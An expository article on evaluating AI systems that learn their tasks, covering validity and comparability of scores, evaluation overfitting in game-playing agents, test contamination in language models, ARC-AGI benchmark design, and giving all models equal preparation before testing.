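# Evaluating AI systems that learn their tasks: validity, comparability and the reading of earlier results

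## What changes when the system under test has learned its task

Evaluating an artificial intelligence (AI) system means giving it tasks, recording how well it does them and drawing a conclusion from the results. The conclusion can be modest (this program sorts the post well enough to use) or large (this program can reason). For much of the field's history, the people who built a system also worked out how it would do its task and wrote that method as code, so its score was a fairly direct measure of their work. Most AI systems now in wide use got their abilities through training, in which a general procedure adjusted them over many examples or extensive practice until they did well. Their scores depend on what they practised, for how long, and whether they keep learning during the test.

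A programmed system performs a particular task using a method that people wrote for it, while a learning system gains its ability at the task from training or experience. Even if both get the same score on the same test, that score supports different conclusions about each.

### A chess program and an Atari player

The version of Stockfish, a free chess program, that won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship is a good example of a programmed system. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) described how it works in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* because they wanted an opponent for their own learning system. Stockfish turns a position *s* into a long list of numbers φ(*s*) representing features that people devised, including the material on each side, the pawn structure, the safety of the king, and whether a player still has both bishops.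 Each feature has a weight, and the position's score is the weighted sum, *v* = φ(*s*)·*w*. The program then searches about 70 million positions a second, dropping lines that cannot matter by rules that people also wrote for chess.

That program will be the same player tomorrow if it runs on the same machine with the same thinking time, because it learns nothing from its past games. A test of a programmed system is largely a test of its programmers. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, credits the 1997 defeat of the world chess champion Garry Kasparov to the research team behind IBM's Deep Blue, with the help of a powerful computer.

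The distinction between the two kinds is not perfectly sharp. Stockfish's makers set its weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning, which is already a little learning. Chess programs have also changed since 2016. *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) recounts that modern versions of Stockfish judge positions with a neural network (a large set of adjustable numbers that training shapes), and *Diversifying AI* (2023) reports that almost all modern engines have replaced the human-designed score with a learned one. The hand-written chess program is now mostly historical, but it is still a useful example.

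Silver and colleagues' AlphaZero started from random play, knowing only the rules, and improved by playing against itself. They rated it on the same Elo scale as Stockfish, using results against other players. Stockfish's rating is fixed for a given thinking time, but AlphaZero's changed throughout training and passed Stockfish's after about 300,000 of its 700,000 training steps, four hours in. A tester who compared them at two hours would have reported that Stockfish, the hand-written program, was stronger, which was true of AlphaZero at that stage. Hours are also a poor unit for measuring training, because 5,000 specialised chips were generating the practice games.

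The stronger claims about learning concern many tasks at once, not a single game such as chess. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, built a platform for testing such claims on games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. They wanted to find methods that work across many tasks without being tailored to any of them. Designers therefore tune their method on five games and then apply it to 50 others, which Bellemare and colleagues drew at random from a pool of 123. On each game the learner plays 5,000 practice episodes and then 500 more with learning switched off, and only those 500 count. The designers have not tuned their method on the 50 games, but the learner has practised each of them at length before it is scored. One method, which tried to pick out objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the five tuning games and far worse on the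 rest, a drop that scores on the tuning games alone would not have shown.

The best-known result on this platform came in 2015, when Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues presented the deep Q-network (DQN) in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. Its only inputs were the screen and the game score, and it learned by trial and error which actions led to points. Of the 49 games tested, it beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 and got more than 75% of a professional games tester's score on 29. Mnih and colleagues used the same network design, learning procedure and settings for every game.

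Mnih and colleagues trained a separate network on each of the 49 games, so no single agent played them all. Only the training recipe stayed the same. The Breakout network had never seen Boxing, and it might not have had the right outputs to play it, because each network has one output for each valid action and the number of valid actions ranged from 4 to 18. The recipe also had a small advantage on five of the 49 games, because Mnih and colleagues chose its settings by an informal search on those five.

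The comparison with the human tester needs the same care. Mnih and colleagues normalised every score as

100 × (DQN − random play) / (human − random play),

so that 0 means no better than pressing buttons at random and 100 means level with the tester. The tester had about two hours of practice on each game. DQN had 50 million frames, about 38 days of play, which is some 450 times as long. Two hours into its own training on a game, by the published schedule, DQN was still picking about nine actions in ten at random. None of this appears in the percentage. (The imbalance does not all run one way, since the tester also brought a lifetime of watching objects fall and bounce, and a career of other games.)

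A rating for the 2016 Stockfish measures a program, whereas DQN's score on Breakout measures a program plus 38 days of experience playing Breakout. Changing that experience changes the score, even if the code stays the same. Researchers did vary such conditions. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) found that users of the platform were evaluating their agents in quite diverse ways, so two published scores on the same game may not rest on the same experience.

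### Where the learning happens

DQN did all its learning before the test began. A present-day system may learn in three places.

One stage of learning is training proper, which builds the system from a random starting point. A large language model, a network that learns to predict text and then to answer requests, trains on an enormous body of writing that outsiders usually cannot inspect.

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of data. Burden (2024) notes in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that it costs little compared with training a new model. Fine-tuning is therefore common, and two systems with the same model name may differ because someone recently fine-tuned one of them.

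Finally, a system can learn during the test itself, even if the network's weights don't change. A model with a few worked examples in its context (the text available to it when it answers) can often do a task it would otherwise do badly, which researchers call few-shot learning. Designers can also attach a memory that stores notes on earlier items and retrieves them for later ones. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested some systems that simply kept their earlier experience in context and others with dedicated memory.

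If a system keeps learning after its release, its score on new tasks combines what it learned beforehand with what it learned during the test. *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (2026) avoids this by freezing the learned material before the test starts. Freezing is the right choice for measuring what the earlier learning achieved, but the wrong one for a customer who will let the system keep learning.

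Wiping a system's memory between items carries its own assumption. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018) argues that a test with a single trial, or with a reset after every trial, and with no rewards along the way, can only suit a system that somebody has already specialised for the task. Without resets, earlier trials affect later ones. The claim about specialisation now looks too strong, because a language model can take on an unfamiliar task from written instructions. A weaker claim still holds, which is that when a test has a single trial or resets after each one, the system either had what the test gives credit for before the trial or acquired it within that trial.

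A fixed test set rewards careful tuning for that test set, and *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) points out that the resulting accuracy looks the same whether a person or the system did the tuning. An evaluator therefore cannot tell from the score alone which kind of system was tested.

Three terms from measurement theory help distinguish the problems. Validity is how well the evidence supports a conclusion drawn from a score. Reliability is how closely scores agree across repeats of the same test under the same conditions. Comparability is how far a difference between two scores reflects a difference between the systems rather than a difference in how they were prepared or tested.

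Learning makes validity, repeatability and comparability harder to establish. The DQN results support the conclusion that the recipe can learn many Atari games, but not that a single agent can play many of them. If a system remembers the last test, giving it again is no longer the same test. Scores reached after two hours of practice are also hard to compare with scores reached after 38 days. Burden argues that the basic purpose of evaluation is prediction, since people test a system because they expect the result to hold when they use it. If the system is still learning, using it changes it, and the result may no longer hold.

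### Testing for tasks and testing for abilities

Because a score can reflect so many things, an evaluator has to decide what it should measure. Hernández-Orallo's 2016 paper distinguishes two kinds of evaluation. Task-oriented evaluation measures how well a system does a specified task. Ability-oriented evaluation tries to measure what a system can do or learn to do, including on tasks its makers never considered.

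The task-oriented version has a simple formula. Let *M* be a set of problems, π the system, *R*(π, μ) its result on a problem μ, and *p*(μ) the weight or probability of that problem. The average performance is then

Φ(π, *M*, *p*) = Σ *p*(μ) · E[*R*(π, μ)],

where the sum runs over the problems in *M* and E is the expected value, since results can vary from one attempt to the next. If *M* really is the job, nothing more is needed. Someone buying a machine to read postcodes wants Φ on postcodes and has no reason to care whether the machine understands addresses.

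Reading Φ as a sign of something wider can mislead. Hernández-Orallo describes a trick known as the "big switch", in which a program recognises which of several known problems it is facing and runs the ready-made solution for it. His best example is a program of under 1,000 lines that Sanghi and Dowe wrote in 2003 for certain kinds of IQ question they had seen beforehand. Across a dozen IQ tests it averaged about 96, where people average about 100. That score is a valid measure of how the program did on those tests, but nobody thought the program intelligent, and its creators said outright that it was not.

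Hernández-Orallo treats an ability as a property that lets its owner perform well over a range of tasks. Tasks are the instruments, and the ability is the construct, which the test is meant to measure but nobody can observe directly. Burden makes the same distinction, between performance-oriented and capability-oriented evaluation, and illustrates it with mazes. A tester can report that a system solved 80% of the mazes in a set, or the size of the largest maze it reliably solves. Using easier mazes raises the percentage but doesn't change that size.

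This takes more work, because the tester needs an account of what makes one maze harder than another and which ability the difficulty draws on. Hernández-Orallo conceded that ability-oriented evaluation in AI was at a very early stage, and he thought that some tests only look ability-oriented. In a competition for planning programs, for example, the entrants never have to work out that a problem calls for planning, because their makers have settled that in advance. He explained the dominance of task-oriented testing partly by the fact that there had been few general systems to test, which is no longer the case. Burden starts from the observation that a single language model handles a wide variety of tasks and that users can combine them at will (one of his examples is an equation solved in Latin verse), so no tester could list them all.

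DQN is hard to classify as task-oriented or ability-oriented. Each of its 49 scores is task-oriented, because it measures how well one network plays one game after a given amount of practice. But people were excited by an ability-oriented claim about the recipe, that it can learn a wide variety of games. The evidence for that claim is fairly good, because 44 of the games were not used to choose the settings. There is no evidence that any trained network has general ability, since nobody tested a network on a game other than the one it was trained on.

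The formula for Φ doesn't capture this difference, because it treats π as a fixed object and has no term for the system's history. It is therefore adequate for Stockfish but omits most of what matters about DQN.

### Performance as a function of knowledge

In *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues argued that a general-purpose system will change over time because it must adapt to situations its designers did not foresee. Nearly all proposals for testing intelligence, from the Turing test onwards, measure a system at a single point in time, so they miss the adaptation that sets general-purpose systems apart from others. They concluded that a proper test would also have to measure how fast the system learns, how well it retains what it learned, how far the learning carries over to other tasks, and how much new learning disturbs the old.

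They write performance as

*P*(*X*, *A*, *K*),

the performance on task *X* of system *A* with knowledge *K*. Knowledge is meant broadly and takes in beliefs, skills and priorities. In effect *K* is everything about the system's thinking that can change, and *A* is what stays fixed. Knowledge has a history, so it gets a notation too: *K*(*X*, *A*, *K*₀, *t*₀:*t*ₙ) is what system *A* knows after starting with *K*₀ and spending the time from *t*₀ to *t*ₙ on task *X*. Put the one inside the other and the result is

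*P*(*X*, *A*, *K*(*X*, *A*, *K*₀, *t*₀:*t*ₙ)),

the performance on a task after a given amount of practice at it. Let *t*ₙ vary and this traces a learning curve. A conventional test score is one point on the curve, usually with no label to show where along it the point lies.

This notation covers the earlier examples. The 2016 Stockfish does not learn from play, so *K* stays constant and *P*(*X*, *A*, *K*) depends only on the task and the program. For DQN, *A* is the recipe, *K*₀ is a network of random numbers, and the span from *t*₀ to *t*ₙ is 38 days. The human tester has a different *A*, a *K*₀ that includes decades of experience, and a span of two hours. Because *A*, *K*₀ and the span all differ between DQN and the tester, a difference in score could come from any of them.

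The same notation covers learning that carries over. Let the system practise on *X* and then test it on another task *Y*:

*P*(*Y*, *A*, *K*(*X*, *A*, *K*₀, *t*₀:*t*ₙ)).

Comparing this with the same system's performance after practice on *Y* itself shows how much was lost by practising on the wrong task. An evaluator can also give the system time on *X* before the full period on *Y*, to see whether the extra experience helps, or split a fixed period between the two, to see whether time on *X* helps more than the same time on *Y* would have. Bieger and colleagues point out that the effect can be negative, since knowledge from *X* may contradict what *Y* requires. Practice on *Y* can also harm performance on *X*, because many learning systems lose an old skill as they acquire a new one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and a retest on *X* after practice on *Y* would reveal it.

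Bieger and colleagues offer a way of stating questions, without experiments, and they say that good answers are largely lacking. A tester cannot read *K* directly, least of all in a neural network, so in practice the tester records the system's experience and hopes that it is a fair stand-in for what the system knows. The boundary between *A* and *K* can also be unclear, as Bieger and colleagues admit. For example, a language model often runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its prompts, memory and tools. By their rule, a file of notes that grows during use belongs to *K*. The instructions that an engineer wrote into the harness presumably belong to *A* until the system gains the power to rewrite them.

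Testing a system at one moment is sometimes appropriate. A hospital that plans to run a frozen system on one well-understood task needs to know *P*(*X*, *A*, *K*) at the moment of purchase, and Bieger and colleagues accept task-specific testing in such cases. They object to drawing general conclusions from these tests, and their objection still holds a decade later. *EdgeBench* (2026) reviews benchmarks for AI agents (systems that act over many steps, with tools) and finds that most still report final outcomes, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests, even when the agent gets feedback and tries again along the way. The survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) raises the same objection to fixed sets of tasks but sensibly recommends keeping them alongside any evolving ones, as baselines that others can reproduce. If both the system and the test change, it is hard to tell which one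 caused a change in the score.

### Four quantities and an invented example

With *K* in view, the question of how good a system is breaks up into at least four questions, each with its own measurement.

*Performance as delivered* is a system's score as it arrives, *P*(*X*, *A*, *K*₀), where *K*₀ is whatever the system retains from its makers' training. Most published scores are of this kind.

*Performance after equal preparation* is a system's score after all the systems have had the same practice at the task. Researchers call this procedure train-before-test. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), it made the rankings of models on two related mathematics tests much more similar.

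*Speed of learning a new task* is the amount of practice a system needs to reach a set level of performance on a task it has not met before. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), for instance, counts the actions a system takes to complete an unfamiliar environment.

*Improvement from earlier tasks* is how much better a system does with its experience of previous items than without it. Asawa and colleagues call this the gain in *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026), and calculate it as a method's score minus the average score of five runs without memory.

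These can come apart completely. Take two systems, A and B, with the following results. All the figures are invented.

| Quantity | System A | System B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score as delivered | 60 | 45 | A, by 15 points |
| Score after equal preparation | 62 | 66 | B, by 4 points |
| Attempts needed to reach 50% on a new task | 40 | 15 | B, by 25 attempts |
| Points gained from earlier tasks | 1 | 9 | B, by 8 points |

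A small firm that wants to install a system and use it as is should buy A. Only the top row applies to such a firm, and A's 15-point lead there is wide. A larger firm that plans to fine-tune on its own records would do better with B, if the extra 4 points are worth the cost of the preparation and its records resemble the test material.

Preparation added 2 points to A and 21 to B. One explanation is that A had practised this kind of task before anyone tested it, so further practice added little. But A might instead respond poorly to further training, and we can't tell which from these four rows. To find out, someone would have to examine what A's training contained or test A on tasks it cannot have practised.

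The number of attempts a system needs matters most to someone whose tasks keep changing, such as a laboratory that sets up a new experiment every week. If the laboratory can make 20 attempts at each new task, B will reach 50% and A will not. If it can make 200, both will reach 50% long before the last attempt, but the figures don't show which will then be ahead, because the system that reaches 50% sooner may not reach the higher level in the end.

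The bottom row is the easiest to misuse. B gains 9 points from experience and A only 1, but that does not by itself make B the better choice for an assistant that someone will keep for months. If each system's score without memory is the same on this series of tasks as it was on delivery, A would score 61 with memory and B 54, so B would still be the weaker assistant at the end of the series. Whether B would catch up over a longer series depends on whether its gain keeps growing, which a single figure for the gain can't show. A is still the better choice for a user with one series of tasks to get through, but a researcher who wants to know which design makes better use of experience should study B.

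## Choosing test tasks that the system has not already learned

In the invented example, system A may have led on delivery only because it had practised that kind of task before the test. An evaluator can guard against this by checking how much each candidate test task differs from what the system has already learned. Most cases fall into one of four degrees of difference.

| Separation between training and test | Example | What a high score supports |
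|---|---|---|
| Same items | An agent practises Breakout and then plays Breakout for its score | It can do these items |
| New items of the same kind | New levels of a game whose other levels the agent has practised | It can do this kind of task |
| New kinds of task in a known format | A grid puzzle with a rule that no training puzzle used | It can work out a new rule when the layout is familiar |
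| Unfamiliar format | A game with unknown controls and no stated goal | It can make headway on something nobody prepared it for |

A test in a higher row isn't necessarily worse. For the postcode reader, new envelopes of the usual kind are enough. The mistake is to treat a result from one row as support for the conclusion in a lower one.

The row a task belongs in also depends on what the system has been trained on. A puzzle that is new to one model may be in another's training data, and an unfamiliar format will become familiar if developers train models on it.

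### Game-playing agents and the levels they practised

For years, researchers in reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) trained an agent on a game and scored it on the same game, which is the case in the top row. They did this on Bellemare and colleagues' Atari platform, for example.

Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues named the general problem "evaluation overfitting" in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (2011), a year before that platform appeared. An algorithm overfits in this sense when it does well in the evaluation but not across the conditions it is meant for, which they call the target distribution. Their extreme case is Mountain Car, a standard test problem. A designer who already knows the best way to drive the car can write it into a program, and that program will beat every program that has to learn.

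Designers try out learning rates, starting values and ways of representing the problem until something works, and every trial on the simulator builds a little more knowledge of the test into the algorithm. Whiteson and colleagues call this environment overfitting and think it is usually unintentional.

Their remedy is to draw the test environments at random from a generalized environment

*G* = ⟨Θ, μ⟩,

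where Θ is a set of environments and μ gives the probability of each. In one competition, for example, the agent had to hover a helicopter in a wind that differed from trial to trial, so no designer could build the right wind into the program. Specialising in *G* is perfectly acceptable if *G* is the job, and Whiteson and colleagues call that fitting. It becomes overfitting when the designer specialises in the test at the job's expense.

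A small experiment of theirs shows what a single test environment can miss. One program adjusted itself to the range of values it observed, another used a fixed range wide enough for every environment, and a third received the correct range each time. Whiteson and colleagues tuned all three on 25 sampled environments and tested them on 100 others, for each of three problems. The self-adjusting program clearly beat the fixed-range one and roughly matched the one with inside information. On a single environment its advantage would vanish, because a designer can find the range by experiment and write it in. (They say openly that they built the comparison to favour the adaptive program.)

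They underestimated the risk that the learned behaviour itself, as opposed to the algorithm, would overfit. They considered this a minor worry in reinforcement learning because a simulator can supply fresh data for every test, but fresh data gives little protection if it comes from the same few levels.

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much this matters. They built CoinRun, a simple platform game in which a character runs from left to right past obstacles to reach a coin. A generator makes as many levels as needed. They trained each agent for the same number of steps, on a set of 100 to 16,000 levels or, for one agent, on an unlimited supply. They then tested every agent, without further training, on levels it had never seen, and repeated the whole experiment five times. The basic network had the same design as DQN's.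 The figures are average percentages of levels completed.

| Training levels | Basic network, practised levels | Basic network, new levels | Deeper network, practised levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 67 | 99 | 67 |
| 500 | 98 | 71 | 99 | 80 |
| 4,000 | 90 | 78 | 98 | 96 |
| 16,000 | 89 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Unlimited | 91 | 90 | 98 | 98 |

With the basic network, the score on practised levels fell from 99 to 89 as the training set grew from 100 levels to 16,000, while the score on new levels rose from 67 to 88. Someone who saw only the scores on practised levels would have picked the agent that did worst on new levels. They would also have missed most of the difference between the two networks, which with 500 training levels was one point on practised levels and nearly ten on new ones.

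The gap between the two scores is a clean measure of overfitting here because the same generator made both the practised and the new levels. The number of levels needed to close the gap varies a lot between games. In a maze game from the same work, agents trained on 1,000 mazes scored 92 on practised mazes and 68 on new ones, and a gap of about one point remained after training on 64,000 mazes.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to Procgen, a collection of 16 generated games. Agents needed to practise on as many as 10,000 levels before they did as well on new levels as on practised ones. Another experiment roughly copied how people had trained Atari agents. The agent always began on the first level rather than a random one, moved to the next when it succeeded and went back to the first when it failed.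 In most games it became competent on the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When Cobbe and colleagues then chose the levels at random, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

This means that an Atari score can't distinguish a skilled player from one that has memorised a route. It doesn't prove that DQN memorised its games, since the games and the learning algorithm were different. Researchers had tried to fix the Atari platform by adding randomness, for instance by sometimes repeating the agent's previous action. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues thought this fix was superficial, because the agent keeps meeting nearly identical situations. In the CoinRun experiments, however, adding randomness during training improved scores on new levels more than any of the standard remedies for overfitting did.

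### Leaked items in language models

With language models, evaluators often cannot tell which row of the table applies. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*. Test designers used to specify both the training data and the test data, so they could keep the two separate. Now developers choose the training data, often without releasing it, while other people choose the test items and often publish them online.

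Two things can spoil a test. Contamination means the training data include the test items themselves, which puts the test in the top row. Training on the test task means the model was trained on material of the same kind but not on any of the items, so a test that its designers intended for the third or fourth row belongs in the second.

One direct check for contamination is to write a new version of the test. GSM8K is a set of grade-school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021, and developers have quoted their scores on it ever since. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote to match GSM8K. Each writer saw three original problems of a given estimated difficulty and wrote new ones with the same number of steps. Other people then solved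 every problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. The team also removed problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K.

The new problems need to match the old ones in difficulty, because a harder set would also lower scores. When 19 people tried to pick the one new problem out of groups of five, they succeeded 21.83% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Another 14 people solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones in 15 minutes (4.36 against 4.07 on average). Two language models not trained on GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

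Several other models did worse on the new problems, by up to 8%. The Phi and Mistral families dropped at almost every size, while the leading models of the time dropped little or not at all. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's own text also tended to drop further, but the relationship was loose (a squared rank correlation of 0.36), so memorised items probably explain only part of the drop. Even the models that dropped had learned some arithmetic, since Phi-2 lost 6% and still solved over half of the new problems.

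The leading models may have had cleaner training data, or they may have been able enough to solve new problems whether or not they had seen similar ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues lean towards ability, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without the drop in score, and its makers are unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Their reasoning is sensible, but the evidence is indirect. Fresh items of the same kind can reveal leaked items but not training on the test task, because a model trained on a million other grade-school problems would do equally well on GSM8K and GSM1k.

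The effect of a leak can also change as training continues. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued training four small models, with 0.5 to 4 billion adjustable numbers, on 25 billion tokens (pieces of text) each. In one version, they deliberately included five copies of the test items from GSM8K and from MBPP, a set of programming problems, among the first 2 billion tokens. The contaminated model's score jumped and then fell, and by the end of this training it was close to the score of the same model trained without the test items, so an evaluator who tested at that point would have concluded that the leak did no harm.

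Kocyigit and Yildirim then put the models through post-training, the further stages that turn a text predictor into a usable assistant. They used only clean material, but the gap came back. It exceeded 2 points in all but one of the cases they report and reached 4 points in the smallest model. Fine-tuning on worked solutions raised the contaminated models' scores only on the leaked tests. Reinforcement learning also gave them an advantage, though a smaller one, on similar tests that had not leaked, so some of what they gained was real skill.

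These are small effects in small models, and the error bars leave out variation between training runs. Whatever the exact size of the gap, a contamination check on an early version of a model does not show that the version people use is uncontaminated.

### Practice at the test's kind of task

Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, tested whether 12 language models, all with training data from before 2023, had been trained on the test tasks. They compared test sets released before a model's developers collected its training data with sets released afterwards. On the older sets, models were significantly more likely to beat a rule that always gives the most common answer. Li and Flanigan found no relation between a set's age and the accuracy of models fine-tuned for it, which is evidence against the explanation that newer sets are harder.

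Comparing dates cannot show whether a model saw leaked test items or practice examples, so the researchers also searched the fine-tuning data of two models, Alpaca and Vicuna. Vicuna's data contained 33 examples of one language task, and Vicuna scored about 10 points higher on that task than the model it was built from. But it also gained about 10 points on a question-answering task for which the search found no examples, so the comparison by date is better evidence.

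A more recent case requires less inference, because Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* how they trained a model to do long jobs by typing commands into a computer. They automatically generated 1,535 practice environments, filtered out benchmark items and fine-tuned an existing model on 2,852 recorded runs. Its scores on two versions of Terminal-Bench, a test of such work, rose by about 14 points.

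This counts as fitting, in Whiteson and colleagues' sense, for anyone who wants a model for that work, and the model also gained more than 11 points on two tests of other practical tasks. But the 14-point gain is a poor measure of how well the original model could cope with unfamiliar work, and it doesn't show that the model's makers have a better method than a rival whose model never had this practice.

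### Learning a puzzle format without seeing the test puzzles

François Chollet designed ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 so that practice would not help. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the puzzles as ones that nobody should be able to prepare for. ARC-AGI-2, which followed in 2025, has the same format but harder puzzles. The organisers score entrants on private puzzles in both tests, so both should belong in the third row.

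*ARC-AGI-3* describes a way round this that needs no leak. A developer asks a model to invent more puzzles in the same format and solve them. A program checks the answers, which is easy because a grid is either right or wrong, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. The developer can repeat this for millions of puzzles. If the private puzzles resemble the public ones closely enough, most of them will be similar to puzzles the model has practised, and it will have little new to work out. The test then belongs in the second row, even though its private set has not leaked.

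Generated puzzles are a normal part of the open competition. The winning entry of 2025 used them heavily and scored 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a year later four teams passed 85% and the best reached 91.25%. It's hard to say how much generated puzzles contributed to such scores, because many of the best entries also keep training on each puzzle's examples during the test.

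The evidence is thinner for the large commercial models. When the organisers tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, they gave it the grids as arrays of numbers, and their instructions did not mention the benchmark or any colours. The model still called 3 green and 6 magenta in its written reasoning, which matches the colour code that ARC puzzles use. A random guess from the ten colours would get both right about once in 90 tries, so luck is a poor explanation.

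The slip is good evidence that the model had been trained on enough ARC material to recognise the format from bare numbers. It doesn't show that private puzzles had leaked or that Google had generated practice puzzles, because the public puzzles had been available for years and a model could learn the colour code from them or from other people's programs for solving them. The slip also doesn't show how many points this familiarity added to the model's score. The colour code alone makes dense training only plausible, though the organisers believe it did happen with the leading models. They leave open whether anyone intended it.

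### The response in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 replaces grid puzzles with small turn-based games that have no instructions and no stated goal. Twenty-five environments are public and serve only as a demonstration. Another 55 are semi-private and are used to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of a leak. The last 55 are fully private and determine the competition results. This nearly reverses the balance in ARC-AGI-2, which had roughly ten public tasks for every private one.

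They also deliberately made the private environments unlike the public ones, with a wider range of game mechanics and little overlap. Generating a million variations on the 25 public environments will therefore cover less of the private set than the same effort would have in ARC-AGI-2. But unlike in CoinRun, a drop in score from the public to the private set doesn't measure overfitting, because the private environments are harder as well as different.

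Scores on the public environments are not evidence of ability. The designers showed this with the same trick as in the Mountain Car example, releasing a program that gets 100% on all of the environments by replaying human moves.

Variety within the benchmark needed a check too, and the designers based one on the length of programs. They asked whether a single program could solve two environments while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions put end to end. With *L* for length, a pair looks too alike when

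*L*(joint program) ≤ ½ · [*L*(first solution) + *L*(second solution)].

Suppose each solution takes 200 lines. The check would count a joint program of 200 lines against the pair, but not one of 300 lines, even though the two solutions would then share half their code. It detects near-copies but misses a good deal of partial similarity. It also can't show that an environment is new to a particular model, because it compares the environments only with one another.

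A model may respond to a new format as if it were a familiar one, so earlier learning can lower a score as well as raise it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the two models repeatedly mistook unfamiliar environments for familiar games, including Tetris, Breakout and CoinRun, and then chose actions to suit the wrong game.

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best leading model scored 0.5% on the semi-private set. By September GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and Faisal reports 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra in December with a special test set-up. In the September test, the model could choose what notes to keep from turn to turn, which may explain some of the rise. Better reasoning or practice on similar games could explain the rest, since anyone has been able to generate such games since the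 format became public. The organisers want their official list to cover only systems that nobody has specially prepared for the benchmark, but they can't inspect how a company trained its model.

### What each safeguard costs

*Private test sets* keep items out of training data, but everyone else has to trust whoever holds them. Whiteson and colleagues thought secrecy could work for a single competition but probably not for comparisons over several years, because the items would have to stay secret throughout. Testing a commercial model also means sending the items to its developer. Zhang, Da and colleagues took two easy precautions with GSM1k that are worth copying. They promised to publish the set by June 2025, or sooner if three unrelated open models reached 95%, and they held back a few extra problems from all developers in case the rest leaked.

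Fresh items take labour to produce. GSM1k kept only 1,205 of 2,108 problems. If a benchmark keeps replacing its items, this year's score is also hard to compare with last year's. Even a recent publication date doesn't guarantee that a system hasn't seen the items. Li and Flanigan suspect that OpenAI had one test set before it was published, because the test set's creators had tried it out on OpenAI's models.

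*Generated items* take little effort to produce once the generator is written, and they allow the same clean comparison as CoinRun. But a developer can use the same generator to give a system unlimited practice, so a high score supports a claim only about that kind of task. A generator that only changes the numbers in a problem covers very little of a subject.

With *disclosure*, the test stays the same and developers report how much of it was in their training data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues looked at 30 models with published results and found enough information for only nine. Four of these had open training data, and the other five had published overlap figures. The standard was lenient, because they did not judge whether developers' counting methods were sound. Disclosure takes the evaluator little work but depends on the developer's cooperation. It also covers only the test items themselves,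 so a developer could truthfully report no overlap after training on many similar items.

The choice of test items depends on the conclusion they are meant to support. Fresh or generated items are enough for a claim about one kind of task, but a claim about new kinds of task requires private items that differ from everything public, along with some account of which tasks the model was trained on.

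Overlap between test tasks and training data can sometimes be detected in the results. A model may score lower on new items of matched difficulty, or its scores may drop sharply on items that date from after its training data ends. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues recount that GPT-4 solved all of ten older programming-contest problems and none of the more recent ones. A model's output may also include something that the test did not supply, such as a colour code, the exact wording of an item or the answer to a broken task that cannot be solved.

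Li and Flanigan note that finding task examples in the training data, or getting a model to reproduce them, is strong evidence that the model trained on the task, but failing to find any is only weak evidence that it didn't. Developers can also fine-tune a model so that it doesn't reveal its training data. Practice on similar tasks is the hardest to detect, because a model with that practice also does well on new test items. An evaluator who suspects it can give every model the same practice instead of looking for a task that none of them has learned.

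## Giving every system the same preparation before the test

Training on the test task usually doesn't break any rules. Developers want models that answer questions and solve problems, so they put questions and problems in the training data. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, assume that nobody can effectively detect or forbid this, and propose giving every model the same practice. They compare training on the test task to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and athletes came to consider it an excellent way to train.

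The proposal partly revives a practice from the 2010s, when researchers fine-tuned every language model on the same labelled examples before comparing them. The practice faded after GPT-3, when putting a few worked examples in the prompt became the usual way to prepare a model for a task.

### Newer and older models at equal compute

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test with four options per question. Base models have learned to predict text but have not yet been turned into assistants. The ones tested had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers).

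The study divided the models into those from before November 2023 and those from after, because developers' reports began to describe practices around then that may amount to training on the test task. Qwen's developers mixed instruction data into pretraining, the long first stage of training. StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their data to look more like question answering, and the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their training text partly by how well trial models did on benchmarks. Moving the cutoff by two months in either direction did not change the conclusions.

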